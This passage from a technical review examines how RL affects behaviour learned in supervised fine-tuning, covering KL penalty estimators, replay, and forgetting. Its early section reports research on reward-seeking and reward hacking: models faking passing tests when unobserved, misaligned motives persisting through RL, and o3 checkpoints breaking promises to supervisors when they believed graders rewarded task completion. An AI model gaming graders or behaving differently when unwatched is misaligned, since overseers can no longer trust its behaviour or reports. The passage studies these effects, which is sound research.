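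The choice of training pairs may also have protected safety. An agent that asks the user to choose between clear options typically scores 2 for helpfulness, and one that completes the task directly scores 3. Plaut used only pairs whose scores differed by at least 2 points, so the helpfulness data probably contained few cases in which completing the task directly was preferred to asking. The data would have discouraged refusal, which typically scores 0, much more than caution. Plaut has also not ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

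Across all the training runs, models that became safer generally became less helpful, and this relationship accounted for 77% of the variation. Training for safety and helpfulness together did not produce agents that did well on both, although the data included examples of behaviour that was both safe and helpful.

*Value Drifts* (2025) found similar persistence in the values that models express. In experiments with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, SFT generally established these values, and later preference optimisation rarely changed them much. The same synthetic preference data, designed to shift the values, had different effects depending on the algorithm. Like Plaut's results, these findings come from preference training and may not carry over to long RLVR runs.

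### The same behaviour for different reasons

A model can behave just as well after RL as before, but for a different reason. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a coding model that could fake a passing test but decides not to because it expects a grader to notice. Meinke calls this reward-seeking, which means that the model reasons about what would earn a reward and acts on that reasoning. Reward hacking means taking unintended actions that earn a high reward, which a model can do without any idea of what a reward is. The coding model seeks reward but doesn't hack it, though it might cheat if it believed that no grader was watching.

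Geodesic uses its simplified model of equally rewarded answers to show how RL could favour one motive over another. It treats the policy as a mixture of motives *m* with weights *w*:

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\sum_m w_m\,\pi_m(a\mid x)$$

Suppose a model can act on three motives. A helpful motive and a misaligned one complete the training tasks equally well, but the misaligned one leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. The third usually fails. The two successful motives earn the same reward, so whichever is more common at the start comes to dominate, as with equally rewarded answers. Swapping their starting weights changes which one dominates but leaves the reward during training identical. Only a test outside the training tasks would show which motive had become dominant.

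The result depends on the two motives earning exactly the same reward. Geodesic points out that a scheming model might sometimes misbehave during training, in which case RL could favour the honest motive even if it started much rarer. A flaw in the grader could instead favour the misaligned motive.

Geodesic also describes an experiment in which Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in language models. They used SFT on a mixture of transcripts to create models that combined several patterns of behaviour, then trained these models with RL. The patterns developed much as they had in the simplified model, and pressure on the training tasks could fail to carry over to other situations. The researchers built in the competing patterns deliberately, so the experiment shows that RL can have this effect but not how often it does in ordinary training.

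Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for reward-seeking in the training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on synthetic documents about what graders and other authorities want. For example, one copy might learn that graders prefer one coding style and users another, while a second copy learns the reverse. If each copy then follows the preference it attributes to graders, beliefs about graders influence the model's behaviour. Stating these preferences in the prompt would be less reliable, because the model might disbelieve the statement or recognise a test.

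Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader during RL, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the later checkpoints were not just more easily influenced by documents.

Another test made the model choose between completing a task and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents stated that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when they stated that it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint could therefore look much more honest than the early one if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

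The results of this run show that a model's good behaviour can depend on what it believes the grader prefers. They do not show that RL erased trained-in honesty, because the run had no safety training. Højmark and colleagues also found that training GPT-OSS-120B to hack rewards raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on the open model OLMo 3 before and after RLVR and could not reproduce the effect. Because OLMo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, including their training data, the comparison cannot show why only o3 became more sensitive to the grader.

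The variety of training tasks might be one reason some models become reward-seeking. Suppose RL runs for 1,000 steps, split evenly across 10 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind gets about 100 steps of reinforcement, while a general strategy, such as working out what the grader rewards, can benefit from all 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, the narrow habit gets about 10 steps. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very unlikely.

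*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) develops a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work across many tasks. Developers often add variety to stop a model from learning narrow shortcuts, but Højmark and colleagues warn that this may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what each new grader rewards will keep scoring well.

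## Penalising distance from the supervised model

A KL penalty is the most direct way to keep a policy close to its SFT model during RL. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) traces its use on sequence models to Jaques and colleagues (2017), who wanted to retain what a model had learned from data while RL trained it on a task-specific reward. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to language models trained on human preferences, and it became a standard part of RLHF. Many recent recipes for reasoning models leave it out. The penalty can keep behaviour on the RL prompts close to that of the SFT model, but there is much less evidence that it protects other abilities.

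### The charge for each token

After the policy samples a token, the training program looks up the token's probability under the policy, *p*, and under the reference model, *q*. The charge is

$$c=\beta\,\ln\frac{p}{q}$$

Both probabilities depend on the prompt and the tokens so far. Suppose the policy gives the token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25. The log-ratio is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so with β = 0.05 the program subtracts 0.035 from the reward. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would add 0.035. The penalty for a single token can therefore be negative, but the average penalty over the policy's samples is β times a KL divergence, which is never negative.

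The log-ratios add up over a response. A 1,000-token answer that averages 0.01 nats per token has a total of 10 nats, and at β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer. A long chain of thought can therefore incur a large penalty even if the policy hardly differs from the reference model at any one token.

Ziegler and colleagues did not fix β in advance. As Lambert describes, they chose a target KL, *D*₀, and kept adjusting β according to the current KL, *D*:

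$$\beta_{\text{new}}=\beta\,(1+0.1\,e),\qquad e=\min\bigl(0.2,\;\max(-0.2,\;D/D_0-1)\bigr)$$

If the KL is 50% above the target, the formula limits *e* to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. At that rate β doubles in about 35 updates. The controller brings runs with different random seeds to similar distances from the reference model, which makes them easier to compare. It controls how far the policy moves but not which behaviours the policy loses. Most developers now use a small fixed β or none, and the widely used TRL library has removed its adaptive controller.

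### Estimating the divergence

An exact KL would require a sum over every possible response, so programs estimate it from samples. Let ρ be the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's. The three common estimators, which John Schulman described in a blog post, are

$$k_1=-\ln\rho,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\ln\rho)^2,\qquad k_3=\rho-1-\ln\rho$$

The table completes the example above with a second token, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

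| | Policy | Reference | *k*₁ | *k*₂ | *k*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
| Token B | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.405 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| Average over the policy | | | 0.144 | 0.161 | 0.144 |

The true KL is 0.144 nats. Both *k*₁ and *k*₃ match it on average, while *k*₂ is slightly too high. GRPO uses *k*₃, which is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample than *k*₁.

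### Placements that give the wrong gradient

A training program can subtract the distance estimate from the reward or add it to the loss. When the estimate is in the reward, the program treats it as a constant, and RL makes responses with high estimates less likely. When it is in the loss, the program differentiates it directly. RLHF with PPO traditionally put the penalty in the reward, and GRPO popularised putting it in the loss.

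These placements are not equivalent. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each response and how often the policy gives that response, so the true gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k\,\nabla\ln\pi]$$

Putting the estimate in the loss gives only the first term of the gradient, and putting it in the reward gives only the second. For *k*₁, the first term averages to zero, so the estimate gives the correct gradient when it is in the reward and adds only noise when it is in the loss.

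*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) reports mistakes of this kind in several open-source projects. It also shows that differentiating *k*₃ gives the gradient of the forward KL, although *k*₃ estimates the reverse KL. Differentiating *k*₂ gives the correct gradient for a single token, even though *k*₂ is a biased estimate. In longer responses, each token also affects the penalties on later tokens, but a loss computed token by token ignores this effect.

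Shah and colleagues tested four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with values of β from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| *k*₁ in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| *k*₁ in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| *k*₃ in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| *k*₃ in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

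Adding the same estimator to both the reward and the loss also gives the correct gradient. In a shorter test with Qwen at β = 0.1, every version with the correct gradient outperformed adding *k*₃ to the loss. *k*₃ can also fail in language models that generate text by diffusion, where *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found it unstable and *k*₂ stable.

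The error matters little while the policy stays near the reference model, because the two directions of KL are then almost equal. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on mathematics, using *k*₃ in the loss gave about the same reward at a given KL as using a correct gradient. They then trained the model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, which was much further away, and it made little progress with *k*₃ in the loss. They suspect that the error could also matter in long RL runs.

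### Which losses each direction punishes

The accidental forward KL could help retention. In the earlier example, the reference model uses two phrasings equally often and the policy has moved to 0.99 and 0.01. The slope of the penalty with respect to the difference between the two scores is 0.05 for the reverse KL and 0.49 for the forward KL, so the forward penalty pushes about ten times as hard to restore the lost phrasing.

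The best policies under the two penalties differ as well. For a forward penalty, Tang and Munos give

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)}$$

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier case of two equally common responses with rewards of 1 and 0, let β = 0.1. A reverse penalty leaves the response without a reward at a probability of about 0.00005, and a forward penalty leaves it at 0.048. If the SFT examples had the same even split, the SFT loss would rise by 4.31 nats under the reverse penalty but only 0.85 under the forward one. This protection also extends to the mistakes of the SFT model.

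Sampling weakens the forward penalty in practice. With *k*₃ in the loss, nearly all the push towards the lost phrasing comes from the rare samples that contain it. If the phrasing has a probability of 0.01, a group of eight samples misses it 92% of the time. Once the policy stops producing the phrasing entirely, the penalty no longer pulls it back. Computing the KL over the whole vocabulary at each position avoids this problem for single tokens, but it still doesn't measure the KL after openings that the policy no longer samples.

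### Behaviour on other prompts

The penalty compares the two models only on the RL prompts. If those are all mathematics problems, the penalty does not increase when a parameter change ruins translation but leaves the mathematics answers unchanged. It can protect translation only indirectly, because limiting changes to the mathematics answers may also limit changes to the parameters that both tasks use.

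Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, derive a bound that shows which distance would matter for an earlier task:

$$|\eta(\pi_{\text{old}})-\eta(\pi)|\;\le\;B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

Here η is the average reward on the earlier task, *B* is the range of possible rewards and *H* is the maximum response length. *D̄* is the average forward KL per token from the old policy to the new one, measured on the earlier task's prompts and the old policy's responses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and *D̄* is 0.0001, the bound limits the drop in η to 0.07 for responses of 100 tokens and 0.22 for responses of 1,000 tokens. The bound is too loose to predict forgetting, but it shows how a standard penalty differs from *D̄*. The penalty uses the new task's prompts and the new policy's responses, so it can stand in for *D̄* only when the two tasks are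 similar.

Luo and colleagues then trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence, including navigation, medical questions and financial charts. RL caused substantial forgetting. GRPO's KL penalty did not prevent it and made new tasks harder to learn. Lai and colleagues had found little forgetting in a similar experiment, but its datasets were released two to seven years before the model. A model may retain a task more easily if it saw similar material in pretraining, so Luo and colleagues used datasets from May to October 2025.

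Luo and colleagues' remedy penalises parameter changes, as EWC does. EWC needs extra gradient calculations to find the parameters that matter for earlier tasks. Their method instead protects the parameters that changed most during those tasks, on the theory that important parameters tend to receive larger updates. It reduced forgetting at three model sizes and still let the models learn. However, the protected set is empty during the first RL task, so in this form the method adds no protection for earlier SFT during that task.

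### Changing the weight and testing other tasks

A heavier penalty does not reliably give better scores outside the training task. In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, raising the penalty coefficient β lowered scores on mathematics and on college physics, chemistry and biology. Training on mathematics may have improved the science scores, in which case a heavy penalty would limit that gain too. The experiment therefore measures transfer from the training task as well as forgetting.

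The choice of estimator had a large effect in the same tests. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored 19.1% higher in relative terms on the science tests with *k*₁ in the reward than with *k*₃ in the loss, and Llama scored 3.7% higher. On mathematics, the margins were 6.2% for Qwen and 15.9% for Llama. Yet *k*₃ in the loss kept Qwen closer to its starting model, as measured by forward KL, on both mathematics and biology questions. This is some evidence against the idea that a smaller forward KL means better retention, though Shah and colleagues could not explain the difference in scores.

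Chen and colleagues found that removing the penalty usually had little effect on forgetting. The trade-off between learning and forgetting is clearer in supervised training, where *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined a KL penalty with replay. With β = 0.01, the model forgot almost nothing but learned slightly less than under standard fine-tuning. With β = 0.001, it learned as much as under standard fine-tuning and forgot less than a seventh as much. Replay may account for much of this benefit.

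A penalty might also just have the same effect as stopping training earlier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) varied the penalty in RLHF and measured quality with a separate "gold" reward model. Policies at the same KL had the same quality whatever the penalty, so the penalty only made them stop at a lower KL. This result may depend on the training settings, according to the paper. By contrast, Tang and Munos trained policies on mathematics problems with verifiable answers and found that those with a heavier penalty reached the same training reward at a lower KL.

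### When the reference model is poor

A heavy penalty can limit how much a policy improves on a weak SFT model. Suppose the SFT model solves a problem 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β = 0.5, the best policy under the penalty solves the problem only 7% of the time. If the SFT model solves it half the time, the best policy under the same penalty reaches 88%. With β = 0.1, the best policy exceeds 99% even with the weak SFT model, though RL may never find enough correct answers to get there.

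*Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied a KL penalty while drones refined skills they had learned earlier. With a weight of 0.01, performance collapsed quickly, which the paper attributes to rigid imitation of the old behaviour. With no penalty, the drones won hardly any matches against their earlier versions, because game results alone gave too little guidance. With a weight of 0.0001, some checkpoints won more than half of these matches.

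Removing the penalty can also greatly reduce success when the reference model is useful and rewards are rare. *SPIRE* (2024) trained robot policies by behavioural cloning and then RL. Without the penalty, average success over five runs fell from 84% to 17.6% on a three-piece assembly task, and from 74% to 0% on hanging up a tool. The policies immediately abandoned the cloned behaviour and never returned to it. Here the penalty applied to the task the demonstrations had taught, so it covered the behaviour that needed protection.

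Even with a capable reference model, the penalty can reduce accuracy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analysed a small transformer that finds paths through a network of 100 points. Without a penalty, the variety of its paths kept shrinking even after it had reached 100% accuracy on the training problems. The penalty preserved variety, which helped on new problems, but it sometimes reduced accuracy.

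### The case for dropping the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes the penalty on the grounds that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of thought. Qwen2.5-32B scored 50% on the 2024 AIME with the full recipe, compared with 30% with ordinary GRPO. The paper breaks this gain down by technique but does not test the removal of the penalty separately. *UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO in omitting the penalty.

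The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It describes training a 7-billion-parameter model with β = 0.001, then continuing from the resulting checkpoint either with the same penalty or with none. In the run that kept the penalty, it pulled the policy back until the KL from the original model was close to zero, and the AIME score stopped improving. The penalty seems to have undone part of what the model learned in the first stage of RL. The released models used no penalty at any stage.

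Shah and colleagues also got the best results without a penalty when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the inputs and outputs of programs. These comparisons show that the penalty can slow learning. They all measure performance on the kind of task being trained, so they do not show what the model loses on other kinds of task without the penalty.

### The case for keeping it and resetting the reference

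NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues for a very light penalty, with β = 0.0001. The company trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Without the penalty, the policy's entropy fell sharply early in training. The penalty slowed this fall, as did a looser upper limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability.

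The researchers suggest that arguments against the penalty apply mainly to base models that have had no SFT, whereas their own model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. But the Skywork model had the same kind of training, and the penalty still held it back. The different result may be because the Skywork penalty had ten times the weight and measured distance from the original model throughout training.

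NVIDIA's researchers periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. When they extended the first run without such a reset, scores on a programming benchmark fell sharply. After a reset, the model recovered and kept improving. Each reset also cleared the optimiser's stored statistics, so the experiment cannot show which change helped.

The whole recipe raised average scores by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from the model learning to put answers in the required tags. The tests covered the same areas as the training, so they provide little evidence about forgetting in other areas.

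Resets weaken the link to the SFT model, because each new reference model lacks whatever the policy has already lost. In the same case with β = 0.5, if every round of training reaches its optimum, the probability of the unrewarded response falls from 12% after one round to 1.8% after two and 0.25% after three. In theory, *n* rounds with resets end at the same policy as one round with β divided by *n*.

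Real training does not reach these optima, and resets can work better than a lighter penalty. In RLHF experiments, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resets beat both a smaller β from the start and a β that shrank each round. Its explanation is that resets keep the policy near responses that the reward model can judge accurately. This supports using resets against reward hacking but does not show that they preserve SFT behaviour.

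### Practice in 2026

Some tool-using models omit the penalty. GLM-5 dropped it to speed up improvement, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use no reference model, according to Lambert. Lambert and colleagues tested a small penalty for TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to zero. Software libraries still differ. Open-instruct has a fixed β of 0.05 in the loss, while Prime-RL seems to have removed its KL loss.

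Developers of these agents worry more about the gap between the policy being trained and the slightly different policy that generated the samples. This gap grows when tasks take many turns, when samples come from an older version of the policy, or when the generation and training software compute slightly different probabilities. In TMax, there were no instabilities below 5 turns, but they increased beyond 10. Training for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 therefore ignores tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two policies.

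A KL penalty can also help with this problem. Shah and colleagues trained models on samples that were 5 to 20 updates old and found that adding *k*₁ to the reward or *k*₃ to the loss stabilised otherwise unstable runs. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), models trained from scratch with rare rewards got worse under GRPO unless a penalty kept them near the policy that had generated the samples.

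Limits on each update slow forgetting but do not cap it, because they are measured from the policy that generated the samples, and that policy keeps changing. If each update can raise a token's probability by at most 20%, ten updates can still multiply it by about six. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that PPO's limit on each update made the KL from the initial model grow much more slowly. Only a penalty measured from the SFT model itself applies to the policy's total distance from that model.

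## Replaying supervised data during RL

Replay mixes examples from an earlier training stage into RL and keeps fitting the policy to them, whereas a KL penalty on the RL prompts does not use the earlier data. Replay can therefore protect abilities that the RL prompts never exercise. It also takes extra compute, and it can keep the policy imitating examples after it has learned to produce better responses.

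### The combined objective

Let *D* be the earlier data and γ the weight on replay. The policy then maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}[\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$$

If *D* contains the SFT examples, the second term is the SFT loss with its sign reversed. Replay then acts like a forward KL penalty on the earlier prompts, and it does not require the policy to still sample the old responses.

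The RL and replay terms can push the policy in opposite directions on the same prompt. Suppose the earlier data always contain response A, but the reward is 1 for response B and 0 for A. If *p* is the current probability of A, an RL step lowers A's score by *p*(1 − *p*) and a replay step raises it by γ(1 − *p*). The two cancel when *p* equals γ. With γ = 0.1, the policy ends up giving A 10% of the time, and with γ of 1 or more it ends up always giving A. As A becomes rare, the push from RL fades but the one from replay does not, so A can't disappear, even if it is a mistake.

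More often the prompts differ, and the terms conflict only through shared parameters. Let *g_R* be the gradient of the reward and *g_D* the gradient of the log-likelihood of the earlier data. A small combined step of size η changes that log-likelihood by about

$$\eta\,\bigl(g_R\cdot g_D+\gamma\,\lVert g_D\rVert^2\bigr)$$

If *g_R* has length 2, *g_D* has length 1 and their inner product is −0.6, the fit to the earlier data improves when γ exceeds 0.6. The reward rises when γ is below 6.7, so a wide range of values of γ improves both. If the model already fits the earlier data as well as it can, *g_D* is close to zero, and replay has little effect until RL has worsened that fit.

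Cloning replay, which preserved skills in Montezuma's Revenge and the robot tasks, follows the same principle but matches the old policy's full action probabilities.

### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

The best-known use of replay in language models is OpenAI's InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations and then ran PPO against a reward model, with a KL penalty (β = 0.02) relative to the SFT model. People preferred the resulting model's outputs, but its scores on several public benchmarks fell, a loss the researchers called an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they added gradients from GPT-3's pretraining text to each PPO update.

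The table shows how the 175-billion-parameter models scored when given a few worked examples in the prompt. HellaSwag tests common sense and is scored as a percentage. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP requires more reasoning. Both use F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining data |
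|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Replay reversed the whole loss on SQuAD and about three-quarters of the loss on DROP and translation. It worked less well on DROP when the prompt contained no examples, where GPT-3 scored 27.5, the RLHF model 13.1 and the model with replay 15.2. The SFT model had already fallen to 15.8, so RL seems to have caused little of that loss.

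The comparison with the SFT column is only approximate, because the SFT model was trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations, while the RL runs started from models trained for two passes with 10% pretraining data mixed in.

Ouyang and colleagues tried raising the KL penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Even with β at 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, performance on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered, and the reward fell considerably. Using GPT-3 instead of the SFT model as the reference gave similar results. A replay weight of 20 or more reversed the declines on both benchmarks with only a small drop in reward. Replay probably worked better because it trained the policy on the much wider range of text from which GPT-3 had learned, while the penalty compared the models on customers' prompts. The final models used a replay weight of 27.8, which is not comparable with the weights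 in the examples above because it depends on how the program scales the two training losses.

Replay hardly changed human ratings, but it reduced truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the smallest GPT-3 model gave true answers 31.2% of the time. RLHF raised this to 54.6%, but RLHF with replay scored 29.7%, below the original score. At 175 billion parameters the drop was much smaller, from 75.5% with RLHF alone to 71.2% with replay. Web text contains many misconceptions, so replaying it may have retrained the small model to repeat them.

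Even with replay, the smallest model's scores on DROP and SQuAD fell from above GPT-3's level to slightly below it when the researchers doubled the length of RL.

These results concern abilities learned in pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues replayed pretraining text, not the demonstrations, so their experiment does not show whether replaying the demonstrations would have kept the policy closer to what SFT taught.

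### A weight that fades

In robotics, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2017) used replay mainly to speed up learning. Their paper, *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, introduced demonstration-augmented policy gradient. A simulated robot hand first learned from a small set of human demonstrations by behavioural cloning, then practised tasks such as opening a door and hammering a nail. Each RL update added an imitation term:

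$$g=\sum_{(s,a)\sim\pi}A(s,a)\,\nabla\ln\pi(a\mid s)\;+\;\lambda_0\lambda_1^{k}A_{\max}\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\nabla\ln\pi(a\mid s)$$

Here *A* is the advantage, *A*_max is the largest advantage in the current samples, and *k* is the number of updates so far. Multiplying by *A*_max keeps the imitation term in proportion to the RL term. Because λ₁ is below 1, the imitation weight shrinks with every update. With λ₁ = 0.95, it falls to 8% of its starting value after 50 updates and 0.6% after 100.

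The fading weight lets the robot surpass its demonstrators once it can earn reward unaided. It works well when the demonstrations show the task that RL is practising, because the reward continues to train that task as imitation fades. A skill that RL does not practise would lose its protection against forgetting as the weight shrank, so the fixed weight that Wołczyk and colleagues used for cloning replay is safer for such skills.

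### Demonstrations in RL for reasoning

Several recent methods for training reasoning models add worked solutions from a stronger model to RL. LUFFY and SRFT both start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and train on about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Both use the same problems for RL and imitation.

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes LUFFY, which puts one DeepSeek-R1 solution in each GRPO group with seven of the model's own. The R1 solution's advantage is its reward minus the group average, so the model imitates it most on problems the model can't solve. If all seven of the model's attempts fail, the average reward is 1/8 and the R1 solution's advantage is 0.875. The advantage falls to 0.5 if three attempts succeed and to zero if all seven do.

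A second adjustment concerns individual tokens. In the basic version, the imitation gradient for a token is proportional to the probability π that the policy already gives it, so the model learns little from unfamiliar steps. LUFFY replaces this factor with

$$\frac{c\,\pi}{(\pi+c)^2},\qquad c=0.1$$

The factor rises from 0.01 to 0.083 for a token with probability 0.01 and falls from 0.9 to 0.09 for a token with probability 0.9. Without this change, the model improved quickly at first but ended up performing about as well as one trained with ordinary RL.

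The table gives average scores in percent. The other benchmarks test science and general academic knowledge.

| Training | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three other benchmarks | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 45.5 | 57.3 | – |
| SFT alone | 44.1 | 47.5 | 192 |
| SFT, then RL | 48.2 | 44.8 | 1,040 |
| RL with an added SFT loss | 40.1 | 46.0 | 1,064 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 | 616 |
| LUFFY, longer run | 50.4 | 61.8 | 1,040 |

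The plain combined objective, in the fourth row, did worse than RL alone on both sets. Yan and colleagues found that rigid imitation made the model's answers excessively long, which also explains much of the compute it used. LUFFY clearly beat RL alone in mathematics, but on the other benchmarks its lead was only half a point until the longer run. Demonstrations also helped where RL had nothing to reinforce. On a hard set of problems, the reward of an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained by RL alone collapsed to zero, while LUFFY kept improving.

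SRFT sets its weights from the policy's entropy *H*. As Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *SRFT*, its loss has four parts: an SFT loss on the demonstrations, an RL loss on the same demonstrations, a term that makes the model's own correct answers more likely and a term that makes its wrong answers less likely. Two of these have variable weights:

$$w_{\text{SFT}}=0.5\,e^{-H},\qquad w_{\text{correct}}=0.1\,e^{H}$$

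When the policy's entropy is 0.2 nats, the SFT weight is 0.41 and the weight on correct answers is 0.12. At 1.5 nats, the weights are 0.11 and 0.45. The policy therefore imitates demonstrations less when it is uncertain, which should limit disruption from demonstrations that differ from its own answers. The model averaged about 59% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 54.5% for SFT followed by RL and 49.3% for RL alone. On three other benchmarks, it scored 62.5%, compared with 54.6% for SFT followed by RL and 49.7% for RL alone.

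Fixing the SFT weight at 1 lowered the mathematics average by 4.0 points, and fixing the other weight at 1 lowered it by 2.9. These results do not show that the weights need to vary with entropy. The variable SFT weight never exceeds 0.5, so a constant of 1 weights the demonstrations at least twice as heavily, and a smaller constant might have done as well.

Fu and colleagues also got a different result from Yan and colleagues when they trained on the plain sum of the two losses. In their preliminary experiment, this method beat RL alone and learned faster than SFT followed by RL. The relative size of the losses may explain the disagreement, since a plain sum gives more influence to whichever loss has larger gradients.

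Fu and colleagues found that, after 350 steps of SFT, performance dipped at the start of RL before recovering. They suggest that RL made the model forget some of what SFT had taught, and that some of the demonstrations were poor. They did not test these explanations separately.

### When supervised training overwrites RL

MIFO is motivated by the opposite concern, that SFT erases what RL has taught. In *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute this to SFT changing the parameters much more than RL does. They also found that removing some of RL's smaller changes hurts performance more. Undoing a random half of the parameter changes after training lowered an RL model's average score from 35.5% to 29.9%, but an SFT model's only from 29.3% to 28.4%.

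The method alternates between RL and SFT:

1. During RL, collect the problems that the model seldom solves, each with a checked solution from a stronger model or a person.
2. When the collection is large enough, rank the blocks of parameters by how much they changed during RL, also counting earlier rounds, and freeze those that changed most.
3. Run SFT on the collected solutions, but compute the loss only at the tokens where the model is most uncertain.
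4. Unfreeze everything and return to RL.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, simple alternation averaged 34.0% over six benchmarks. Restricting the SFT loss to uncertain tokens raised the average to 39.2%, and freezing parameters instead raised it to 38.4%. Doing both raised it to 40.0%, so freezing added 0.8 points once the loss was restricted. At 7 billion parameters, MIFO scored 54.3% and SRFT 54.1%, but MIFO used 1.5% as much SFT data and 20.4% as much RL data.

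These scores make MIFO look efficient, but they are indirect evidence about forgetting. Selective SFT might instead help by avoiding overfitting to another model's style. Yuan and colleagues found that the selective loss reduced weight changes in most layers, though it increased them slightly in three. However, the size of weight changes only weakly predicted forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' image network.

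Both groups favour putting SFT before RL. In one comparison by Fu and colleagues, RL alone averaged 49.4% and SFT alone 47.3%. SFT followed by RL averaged 52.5%, while the reverse order averaged only 37.4%. Adding a KL constraint to the SFT stage in the reverse order raised its score by less than a point.

If SFT had only replaced what RL taught, the model should have ended near the 47.3% of SFT alone, but it ended 10 points lower, so overwriting cannot fully explain this result. Fu and colleagues suggest that RL had made the model less able to learn from later training. For a developer who needs another SFT stage after RL, the evidence supports keeping that stage small and running more RL afterwards. It does not show that RL leaves earlier SFT intact. Yuan and colleagues expect RL to cause little forgetting because its updates are small, but they note that RL could cause more forgetting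 than SFT if it made the larger updates.

### Retention or extra teaching

Higher scores from LUFFY, SRFT and MIFO do not show that replay reduces forgetting, because the demonstrations solve the same kind of problem used in RL and so also teach the model new methods. LUFFY's success on problems where RL earned no reward clearly comes from this teaching. To measure retention separately, researchers need to replay data for an ability outside the RL task and check whether the model keeps that ability.

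In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a design close to this one. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images and text, with RL on visual reasoning problems. Other runs added data on locating objects and reading text in images, using an RL reward for some of the added data and an ordinary supervised loss for some. Only the run marked below used a KL penalty. All figures are percentages.

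| Training | Segmentation | Text recognition | MathVision | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 39.5 | 9.5 | 26.3 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 24.9 | 40.7 |
| With equal replay | 65.2 | 38.1 | 22.1 | 36.1 |
| With equal replay and a KL penalty | 65.1 | 39.6 | 18.4 | 34.0 |
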